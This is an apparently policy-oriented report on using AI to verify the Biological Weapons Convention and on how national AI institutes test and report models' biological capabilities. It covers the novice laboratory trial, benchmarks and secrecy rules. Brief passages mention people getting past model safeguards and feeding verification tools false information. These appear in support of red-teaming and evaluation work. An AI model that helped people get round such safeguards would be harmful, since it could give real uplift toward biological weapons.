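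*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) identifies suspected secret sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that these tips appear to be irreplaceable. Intelligence agencies already use satellite images, trade data and other open sources, but they also have spies. The IAEA may contribute by investigating and by giving the finding an international credibility that an intelligence service lacks. The BWC has no such agency, so even if AI correctly flagged a suspected violation, governments would be left arguing over what to do about it.

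### Why most alarms would probably be false

Even a fairly accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because illegal weapons work is presumably rare. As an invented example, suppose that AI screens 10,000 laboratories and factories worldwide, 10 of which are secretly breaking the convention. Suppose it flags 90% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
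|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty sites | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent sites | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of roughly 509 flags would be right, which is under 2%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the proportion of all sites that are guilty (0.001 in the example), d is the detection rate (0.9), and f is the false alarm rate (0.05). Most flags are false mainly because the base rate is so low. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.005, would still leave about 50 false alarms for every 9 true ones. For half the flags to be right, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent sites.

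The flags would help analysts choose which sites to examine, though they would be a very poor reason for a diplomat to accuse anyone. In the example, a flagged site is almost 18 times as likely to be guilty as one picked at random. But if each flag took two working days to review, 509 flags would take one person more than four years, and the convention's support unit has only a handful of officials.

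If the analysts then cleared 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly cleared one of the nine guilty sites, about 25 innocent sites and 8 guilty ones would remain. Governments could perhaps handle 33 polite questions, but about three quarters of the questions would concern innocent sites, and the states that received those would have good reason to feel insulted. The analysts might do worse in practice, because they would be reading much the same public sources as the software.

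The invented figures probably overstate how well the system would detect secret programmes. A government running one has good reason to keep it out of procurement notices, while an innocent laboratory does not expect anyone to study its purchases. Nobody knows the real base rate, and confirmed secret programmes, such as the Soviet Union's, are too few and too old to be used to measure a modern system's error rates.

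### Supporters and critics

NTI welcomed Trump's announcement as a promising step. It had already applied machine learning to nuclear proliferation and recommended using AI to find signs of high-risk or illicit biological work, and it was planning its own pilot to test methods. NTI does not expect technology to be enough, and it also wants better confidence-building measures, a stronger support unit, regular reviews of science, and an assessment process modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts assess how well a country could handle a health emergency.

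Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, supports the initiative mainly for political reasons. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, and that some experts increasingly doubt true verification is possible. He agrees that AI will not solve this. He thinks the speech matters because an American president showed interest in strengthening the treaty, and Russia, which often obstructs BWC talks, called the proposal "brilliant".

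Fluegel advised giving Trump reasons to stay interested. The United States could supply poorer countries with American AI tools for medical research and for writing their confidence-building reports. This would meet demands for cooperation under Article X and create a market for American technology. It is a shrewd argument for using AI in the convention's work, but it has little bearing on whether AI could catch a state cheating. Fluegel also warned that the administration might abandon the commitment if nobody turned it into a dialogue. The American delegation put nothing in writing about the commitment in December, which gave that warning some support.

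The Trench is harsher, objecting that DiNanno's side event barely touched on verification when it had expected concept notes or a working paper. It recalls three earlier BWC meetings at which an American secretary or under secretary of state appeared, each time addressing the delegates in the official sessions. The speakers at DiNanno's event sidestepped questions from a representative of a non-governmental organisation about how to make AI ready for verification, how to ensure that it worked, and how to stop confidence in it from eroding.

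These failings reflect the administration's preparation more than the idea itself. A better-prepared government could still propose a workable scheme, but it would have to answer the same three questions.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London is more sympathetic. In *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), a civil society statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, she accepted that AI could find patterns in research and production without exposing commercial secrets. But she argued that AI can only supplement the human and institutional foundations of trust, such as declarations, consultations and, where necessary, visits. She wanted states to define the purpose of verification before choosing the tools.

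The American initiative started with AI and then looked for uses, rather than the reverse. The order matters because designers have to choose between missing guilty sites and troubling innocent ones, and the right balance depends on what the system is for. States that wanted to deter cheating might accept many false alarms, but if they mainly wanted to build confidence in one another, a system that sent out dozens of mistaken questions each year could do more harm than good.

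Technical progress may not settle that choice. The BWC's Working Group discussed verification for three days in December 2023. According to *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024), the group recognised new possibilities in open-source information and microbial forensics that negotiators in the 1990s did not have. Revill thinks a gap remains between what is technically possible and how member states see it.

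### A digital verification exercise

Cassidy Nelson's proposal, which UNIDIR published among its panellists' recommendations, is the most practical way to find out whether AI checking works. The Working Group's draft report encourages states to hold trials of verification measures, which in the past have been physical exercises such as mock inspections. Nelson wants states to hold a digital trial, using AI to search open sources and trade data for simulated non-compliance.

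A small team could, for instance, invent secret programmes and add signs of them, such as purchases, shipments and missing publications, to a copy of real data. Several groups would then try to find them. Because the organisers would know which programmes were invented, they could count how many each group found and how many innocent sites it flagged, which nobody can do with real states. The test would not require inspectors to travel or governments to give them access to laboratories.

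Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary pilot using real confidence-building reports and public data. Its organisers would judge it by how complete the reports became, how many questions states asked and resolved, how many states took part, and whether they found the process fair and manageable. These are sensible measures of whether governments would tolerate the system, but they don't measure how often it was wrong. Nelson's exercise would, so states would do best to run it before the pilot.

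The organisers would have to be careful in interpreting the results, because the reliability of a flag depends on how many sites have secret programmes. With the error rates in the invented example, about 95% of flags would be correct if half the sites in the exercise had secret programmes, but less than 2% would be correct in the example itself, where such sites are much rarer. The planted cases would also reflect the organisers' idea of a secret programme, and a real one might look quite different.

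### Could the national institutes test the tools?

National AI institutes deal every day with the questions that went unanswered in Geneva. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends periodic red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because hostile states or individuals might feed it false information or trick it into misbehaving. It does not name anyone to do this. NTI's statement, Fluegel's article, Nelson's recommendations and Lentzos's statement do not assign the task to the institutes either, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone else has proposed doing so.

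The institutes could help with verification. AISI has long experience of getting past AI safeguards. The network's joint exercises also offer lessons about settings and languages that apply here, since two governments using the same tool with different settings might get different flags, and a model that reads Farsi or Telugu badly might misread a harmless document from Iran or India. The institutes have less experience with trade data and secret state programmes, so they would need help from customs officials and former inspectors.

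Testing by a single institute would probably not satisfy other states. If CAISI approved an American system, Russia and China would have little reason to accept the result. Testing by the network would be somewhat better, but neither country belongs to it. A digital exercise could include evaluators from several rival countries, each running the same tool on the same invented data. The organisers would have to let them examine the tool closely, but the Georgetown proposal would keep the code and models private and publish summaries for policymakers.

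An institute that tested verification tools would get to know the convention's staff and delegations, but its results would not necessarily show them whether a commercial model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The two kinds of testing would overlap if the verification tool were itself a powerful general-purpose model. Such a model would need a good deal of knowledge about how weapons work is done to recognise signs of it, and ordinary safeguards might make it refuse to discuss the documents it was supposed to analyse. If the developer relaxed those safeguards, the states parties would need evaluations of the tool's capabilities and safeguards before they gave officials in 190 countries access to it.

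## Can a national test result serve as international evidence?

Every proposal to link national testing to the convention or the WHO assumes that delegates who had no part in a British or American test can still use its result. States would have to be able to compare it with another institute's result for the same model. They want to know whether AI has made biological weapons easier to produce, so the result would also have to provide some evidence about that. Institutes can probably solve most of the comparison problem by agreeing on methods and reporting them. Relating a test result to the difficulty of producing weapons is much harder, and the best experiment so far has not resolved that problem.

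### What has to match before two scores can be compared

NTI distinguishes the system being tested from the test procedure. The system is the model together with its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure covers the tasks, the tester's access, how hard the tester tries to get the best performance, the scoring and the baseline. A change in any of these can alter the score, even if the developer has released nothing new.

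| What to fix or report | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer may update a model without changing its public name |
| Reasoning setting | A model that works on a question for longer often answers it better |
| Tools | A model that can search papers or run code may solve tasks it would otherwise fail |
| Safeguards | Some testers count a refusal as a wrong answer, while others leave it out |
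| Tasks | Multiple-choice questions reward lucky guesses much more than open-ended ones |
| Scoring | Graders may disagree, and the average of ten attempts differs from the best of ten |
| Human baseline | "Better than experts" depends on which experts took part, and with what time and resources |

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes an informal comparison in which the reasoning setting and safeguards both affected the results. Two researchers put one harmless question to several models, and one of the researchers, a molecular biologist, graded the models' reports. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 85% at its "max" reasoning setting and 75% at "high". Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, although the earlier Opus 5 had answered and scored 75%. Recording the refusal as zero would have made the newer model appear to know less biology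 than the older one. With one question and one grader, the comparison can only illustrate the problem.

The choice between an average and a best score can matter even more. If a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, its average score is 30%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An expert who can recognise the right answer may get close to 97% by asking repeatedly, while a novice who can't will stay closer to 30%.

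Automatic grading can also make institutes' results differ. Institutes need it because specialists are expensive, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, concluded that the accuracy of their own grading software needed more rigorous study. In the network's mathematics exercise, institutes had already reported different scores for the same model, partly because their grading software differed.

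Small tests also produce wide margins of error. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. If a second institute tested Astra on 20 similar tasks and reported 46%, the two results would still be consistent.

### One model, two scores

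In the following invented example, institutes in two countries ask the same version of a model the same 200 questions. Human experts have scored 55% on these questions.

The developer gives Institute A a copy of the model with the safeguards removed. Institute A tests it at the highest reasoning setting, and the model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, or 75%. Institute B tests the version sold to the public, at the setting most customers use. The model refuses 60 questions and answers 140, getting 98 right. Institute B counts refusals as failures, so the model scores 98 out of 200, or 49%.

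Institute A reports that the model scores 20 points above the experts, and Institute B reports that it scores 6 points below them. Both results are valid because the institutes measured different things. Institute A measured the model's full capability, which a government needs to know if the safeguards might fail or the developer plans to let anyone download the model. Institute B measured how much of that capability an ordinary customer can use.

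The details explain most of the gap. The model scored 70% on the questions it answered in B's test, so counting refusals as failures accounts for 21 of the 26 points. The other five might come from the reasoning setting, or the refused questions might have been easier than average. B could find out by running A's copy at B's reasoning setting. A delegate who saw only the two percentages might suspect that one country was exaggerating or that the other was protecting its industry.

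### STREAM as a common form

An existing reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers most of these details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it for chemical and biological tests of AI models, in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist has six parts.

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test relates to, which results would rule a capability in or out, and an example question with a response.
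- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the marking criteria, and how well graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and what the testers did to get the best performance.
- **Model performance:** typical and best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** who the human participants were and how their test differed from the model's, or why there was no human comparison.
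- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, forecasts of near-term performance, the time allowed for reading the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

STREAM would have shown why institutes A and B disagreed, because it would have required both to state which safeguards were active and how they scored answers. It would also help outsiders understand changes to published tests. For instance, OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues see the value of such changes, but outsiders can't follow them unless the developer documents them well. STREAM's summary checklist has no separate line for the reasoning setting, so an international version should add one.

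The standard was written for developers' reports on question-and-answer tests. It offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, and a safeguard evaluation would need different questions. It also covers only the quality of the reporting, so an institute could complete every item for a test that measured nothing useful.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a national institute, and publish that body's statement. If the institute wrote the report, someone else has to check the details, and a second institute would be the obvious candidate.

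STREAM is a good starting point for a common form. Its template is three pages long, so a committee with ten days of meetings a year could read the completed forms. NTI's planned template would add a field for the decision the result should inform. States would probably also want a date by which the institute expects the result to be obsolete, and a plain summary that a health ministry could use.

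### From a score to a change in risk

Even if the institutes report everything and agree that a model scores 80% on laboratory troubleshooting, a state has to accept five further claims to conclude that a biological attack has become more likely.

1. The score reflects the model's real ability, and not memorised answers or a badly run test.
2. The questions resemble a problem that someone making a weapon would face.
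3. A particular kind of person, such as a novice working alone, would otherwise get stuck on that problem.
4. That person can get hold of the model, ask it the right questions and carry out its advice.
5. The same person can get past the remaining obstacles.

The third claim fails if the actor is a state programme whose scientists already know the answer. AI might still let them do something worse than they could before, but a troubleshooting score would be weak evidence of that.

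The fourth claim can fail even when the model is excellent. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about laboratory problems. Leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Biology novices who used AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices beat the experts but scored only about half as high as the models did alone, and they only had to write answers, not do laboratory work.

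The fifth claim matters because an attack has many stages. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker also has to obtain materials, make and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She adds that testing the risk from end to end is very hard.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the stages interact. If an attempt has four stages, its chance of success is

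P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the chance of passing a stage for someone who has passed the earlier ones. With invented values of 1/2, 1/10, 1/10 and 1/5, P is 1 in 1,000. If AI doubles the second value, P also doubles, to 2 in 1,000. But people who needed help with the second stage may be less skilled than those who passed it unaided. If the third value therefore falls to 1/15, P rises only to about 1.3 in 1,000. On the other hand, if AI encouraged more people to try, the danger could grow even if nobody's chance of success improved.

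Forecasters seem to allow for some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they linked a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it should discourage a minister from assuming that a fivefold uplift means a fivefold increase in risk.

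### The laboratory trial of 2025

The most direct evidence on the fourth claim comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants then worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

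The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence of tasks. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

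| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, that interval puts the rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%, or between 1 and 13 people in the group of 77. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

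The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. In planning it, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

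The researchers therefore ran another analysis after seeing the results. It pooled all five tasks, so that tasks with many successes helped to estimate the effect on tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, AI multiplied success by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence itself, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Press reports could easily give the mistaken impression that the 1.42 figure applies to the whole sequence. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, and make a very large effect unlikely.

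Some of the more detailed results favour AI. The AI group progressed further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the other group. Active Site's own account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

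A delegation could accurately tell BWC members that novices with mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without them, but that the trial could not rule out a doubling of the completion rate. It could add that about 95% of the novices with AI did not finish the tasks. It could not say that AI gives novices no help, or that the result applies to experts, teams or later models. It should also mention that one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that had a seat on the study's advisory board but no authority over the design.

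The conditions may have biased the result in either direction. The work was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. But participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, and a determined attacker might have used the models much better than the AI group, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

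### What the transcripts added

People who expected a larger effect often attribute the result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing laboratory work. The participants' ratings partly support this, since both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered another explanation, that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. SecureBio and RAND found this when they analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The finding fits the results of the original study's DNA task, in which the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at a similar rate.

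The distinction matters because models can improve much faster than novices' practical skills. The illustration accompanying the analysis contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. The trial is a poor guide to what novices could do now if bad advice was the main obstacle, but still a fairly good one if the main obstacle was practical skill. The transcripts are some evidence that it was bad advice, but someone would have to give novices correct advice in a laboratory to see whether more of them succeeded.

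No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models is public, so the best direct evidence on novices concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

### Evidence that points to greater risk

The effect of AI looks much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on several sets of biology questions. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The paper also reports that 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

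In AISI's paper-based study, AI multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. If it had done the same for the odds of completing the core sequence in Hong and colleagues' trial, about 25% of the AI group, or 19 people, would have finished, but only four did. Even the lower end of AISI's interval, 2.8, implies about 13 successes, which is close to the maximum consistent with the trial's own interval. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, but a state would be wrong to treat a better plan on paper as proof of a better chance of success in the laboratory.

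AISI also reported that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. The studies may have measured model use differently, or AISI's models may have given better advice. A completed reporting form for each study would help readers choose between these explanations.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. These decisions are consistent with the trial but rest on a different standard of proof. The researchers asked whether there was enough evidence to say that AI helped, while the companies asked whether there was enough to say that it did not. The trial's interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is too wide to support either conclusion. A state that receives a threshold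 decision as evidence needs to know which standard the developer applied.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), by a writer at the University of Virginia, summarizes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led and 100 experts contributed to. According to the summary, the report found that leading models match or exceed experts on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It cited OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, that 61.5% of those are fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. These figures describe what the tools could be used for and how easy they are to obtain, but don't measure how much anyone's success rate has improved.

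General-purpose models may also make those tools easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, call for targeted testing of whether AI agents can carry out biological design. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that agents can use protein design software effectively but are inconsistent over a longer series of steps. An institute that tested a language model without such software could miss what the two can do together.

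There is less evidence on trained scientists, who would get further than novices with the same help. OpenAI reported that one of its models improved a harmless laboratory procedure, but human scientists had to set up and run the experiments, and the gains were specific to that setup. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that researchers should start piloting studies of experts now. Such studies are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

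Much of the evidence on both sides comes from a small group of people. SecureBio wrote the virology test, and Mueller and Donoughe state that all the leading American developers have cited its benchmarks in their safety documents. SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and is part of an EU AI Office contract to deliver biological evaluations. Its staff helped to write STREAM, and it worked on the transcript analysis. If the claim that models beat virologists appears in a developer's document, an institute's document and an international report, a state should check whether all three rely on the same test before counting them as separate findings. The overlap does not make the findings wrong, and results from a shared test are easier to compare.

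### When the old tests stop working

Biology benchmarks were most useful when models did badly on them. If a model fell well short of experts on a test of basic knowledge, a developer could argue that it was unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. According to a METR publication, models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks, so the tests can no longer give that reassurance. A high score also doesn't prove that a model is likely to help, because it leaves most of the five claims unsettled.

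Scores also stop separating the models near the top of the scale. An international body that kept using a test because everyone had agreed to it would then see reassuringly stable scores while the models kept improving.

Harder tests exist, such as LabBench, on which the best two agents met only about two fifths of the criteria for choosing the next experiment. Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They also found, by giving one-sentence hints, that the agents had the knowledge, so the low scores may partly reflect how the testers prompted them. The benchmark comes from a company, has only 20 tasks and concerns ordinary drug discovery and genomics, so it would need much more work before a state could use it as evidence about weapons.

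A METR author proposes running randomised trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older, unrelated benchmark with a similar name. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year to organise and developers launched four leading models while it was running.

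### A study that would settle the question

States need to know whether institutes in different countries get the same score for the same model, and whether models with higher scores give more help in the laboratory. A two-stage study could test both.

In the first stage, at least three institutes or evaluators would test the same open-weight model on harmless biology questions. Using an open-weight model would give them identical copies and prevent the developer from withdrawing access partway through. At least one evaluator should come from outside the institutes' network, preferably from China. Each would first use its own methods, then repeat the test with agreed settings, and finally mark a sample of the answers the others had collected. If the scores converged in the second round, the settings had caused the difference, but if they converged only after the evaluators exchanged answers,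 the marking had caused it.

The second stage would be a randomised trial in at least two countries, again with harmless tasks. One group of novices would have only the internet, a second would have a model from mid-2025, and a third would have a current model with much higher test scores. Including the older model would allow the new results to be compared with those of Hong and colleagues. The organisers would register their analysis plan beforehand and publish the counts regardless of the outcome.

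A new trial would have to be much larger than the first. If 6.6% of the internet group again completed the core sequence, the organisers would need roughly 320 people in each group, or about 960 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At the first trial's cost per person, that comes to about $12 million. METR's author says most of the costs are fixed, so the total might be lower. The organisers could also use the number of steps completed as their main outcome, which would require fewer people because almost everyone completes some steps.

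In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the UK had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is a possible host, but the company money would give other states a reason to ask for outside assessors. NTI's group could help with the design, since its rules allow it to outline studies for organisations to carry out separately.

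Newer models would have replaced the current one by the time the results appeared. But the relationship between test scores and laboratory success, which is what states most need to know, might last longer than any one model. If scores agreed between institutes and the higher-scoring model helped novices more, a national result could reasonably count as international evidence about novices. If scores agreed but did not predict laboratory success, states could use them to compare models but not to judge risk. If institutes still disagreed after fixing their settings and marking, no state should rely on a score from one institute alone.

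## Who could be shown the results?

Someone outside an institute has to see more than a percentage to check its score against another institute's. A link through the BWC or WHO would make the audience very wide. The United States has for years accused Russia and North Korea of running biological weapons programmes. Both governments deny it, and both belong to the BWC and WHO, so they would receive any detailed result sent to every member.

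In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith warns that states accused of such programmes could gain influence over WHO now that American leadership and money are gone. He still argues that the United States should not rule out exchanging intelligence with China on openly available models, because anyone can download them and both countries would suffer from their misuse. His two points are compatible if governments decide separately what to share about each part of a result.

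### Three reasons for secrecy

An institute may hold back part of a result because the content is dangerous, because it belongs to a company, or because a government has classified it. The reason determines which material is withheld and who can lift the restriction, though officials tend to call all of it "sensitive".

| Reason | What it mainly covers | Who can lift it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
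| Danger in the content | Test questions and answers, laboratory protocols, working ways around safeguards | Nobody can make the material safe by giving permission | Often for years |
| Commercial confidentiality | Scores of unreleased models, the design of safeguards, release plans | The developer | Often until the model is released or replaced |
| National security classification | Intelligence about attackers, and comparisons of a model's answers with it | The government that classified it | Until that government declassifies it |

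The score is seldom the dangerous part of a result, since an institute can report that a model got 80% on troubleshooting without publishing the questions. With biological models, information about the training data may also be dangerous. Crook and Pannu (2026) argue that the data used to train such a model largely determine what it can do, and report that more than 100 researchers at the 50th anniversary Asilomar conference endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. If an institute found that one dataset had made a model much more dangerous, the dataset's name might be the part of the report most useful to an attacker.

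Institutes have had little practical guidance on such decisions. RAND's Meselson Center has developed a toolkit for making them, described in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a technical note that has not been peer reviewed. An institute that adopted a published framework like this would still make its own judgements, but outsiders could at least ask whether it had followed the framework.

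Whether commercial secrets can be shared depends on law and contract. It is unconfirmed whether the British and American agreements with developers allow an institute to pass unpublished results to an international body. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains under the Act. It may exchange this information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. Neither the BWC's support unit nor WHO is a national regulator, so the AI Office would probably need the developer's consent, or a new legal basis, to send them anything confidential.

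Classification is the hardest of the three for outsiders to question. A government has good reason to protect its sources, but it could also classify a result because it embarrassed a domestic company. An institute could reduce suspicion of this by giving the reason for each omission and naming whoever decided on it. A foreign delegate would then know whether to ask the company, ask the government, or drop the request.

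### The position of states without an institute

Even if every EU country is counted, the institutes' network covers only 35 of the BWC's 190 states parties. Some of the other 155, such as China, have their own evaluators, but most would have to accept another country's finding without seeing the most important evidence.

*Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, an opinion article in India's Hindustan Times, argues against this, although its subject is the screening of DNA orders. It says India's drug makers have learned from demanding foreign customers that "credibility rests on what an inspector can verify". It argues that India should ask the 2027 Review Conference for a common minimum standard, help for developing nations to meet it, and mutual recognition of trusted assessments. It also says the same rules should apply to Indian facilities as to everyone else's.

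It is unconfirmed whether any developing state has formally made the same argument about AI test results. A delegate who wanted to make it could start from Article X, which gives states parties "the right to participate in" exchanges for peaceful purposes. A finding about how to prevent misuse fits that description fairly well, but a set of questions about making a weapon does not, and other states would be right to refuse to share it.

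The complaint is strongest when a finding comes with a request. Suppose the British government told other states that a free model had become dangerous and asked them to restrict it. Doing so would harm a country whose universities relied on that model, and the country could not examine the test behind the request. It might also notice that the restriction would help companies selling closed models, several of which are American.

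Governments do accept conclusions based on evidence they have not seen. Not every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention reads every inspection file, but the members wrote the rules for those files together, and the organisation that holds the files answers to all the members. No such arrangement covers an AI institute, which answers to its own government.

### How the chemical and nuclear agencies protect secrets

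The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, inspects military sites and commercial factories, so it sees both state and company secrets. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows it to ask only for the minimum it needs. OPCW staff see confidential material only if their work requires it. Plans and photographs needed only for one inspection can stay locked up at the site.

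The OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three classes according to the harm a leak could do.

- "Restricted" information would be prejudicial to the treaty, a state or a company if it got out. General reports on verification can fall into this class.
- "Protected" information could cause substantial damage. Examples include inspection reports and unpublished details of production processes.
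- "Highly protected" information would cause serious damage. Samples, their analysis and detailed lists of a company's customers can belong here.

A state that supplies information chooses its confidentiality class. Under the policy, a document's sensitivity does not determine who receives it, so even a highly protected declaration goes to other states parties if the treaty entitles them to it. The policy also forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a breach of the treaty. States that receive information must protect it at least as well as their own comparable secrets and explain on request how they handle it.

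The IAEA shares less of what it learns from nuclear safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its *Standard Text of an Agreement* prohibits the agency from passing this information to any state, organisation or person, except for specific information that its Board of Governors or staff need. The Board can publish summaries of information on nuclear material only if the states directly concerned agree. A state can also ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, without sending a copy to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

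These rules work because people who break them face consequences. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate, can discipline the staff responsible, and in serious cases can waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. At the IAEA, a state can object to individual inspectors, and staff remain bound by secrecy after they leave.

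Even so, governments complain of leaks. Iran's letter in IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) alleges two decades of them and recalls a 2005 complaint that Western media always obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met. It also objects to the amount of detail in those reports and in technical briefings. Iran was in a long dispute with the agency, which circulated the letter at Iran's request without endorsing its claims. But sharing reports with governments is a likely weak point, because the reports then become much harder to protect, and the BWC has more than five times as many members as the 35-member Board.

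These models apply only in part. OPCW and IAEA inspectors collect a state's secrets and keep them from others, whereas a link would pass an institute's findings to states. The OPCW's rules on what information every state receives and how states must protect it are therefore more useful here than its rules for inspectors.

### What the BWC has instead

The BWC nearly had a similar system. The protocol that negotiators abandoned in 2001 included a chapter on confidentiality. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) counted only ten sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, left in the chapter and its annex. In some ways the draft was stricter than the chemical treaty. Staff would have promised secrecy indefinitely after leaving, and the secretariat would have logged each access to a confidential file and kept the record for ten years. The organisation could not have handled any confidential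 information until its member states had approved the whole regime.

Without the protocol, no organisation exists to employ or discipline such staff. In August 2026, Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the Ninth Review Conference, spoke of a more solid institutional framework for the convention, adding "which it doesn't have at the moment", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft science mechanism mentions assurances of confidentiality, but not who would give them or what would happen to someone who broke them.

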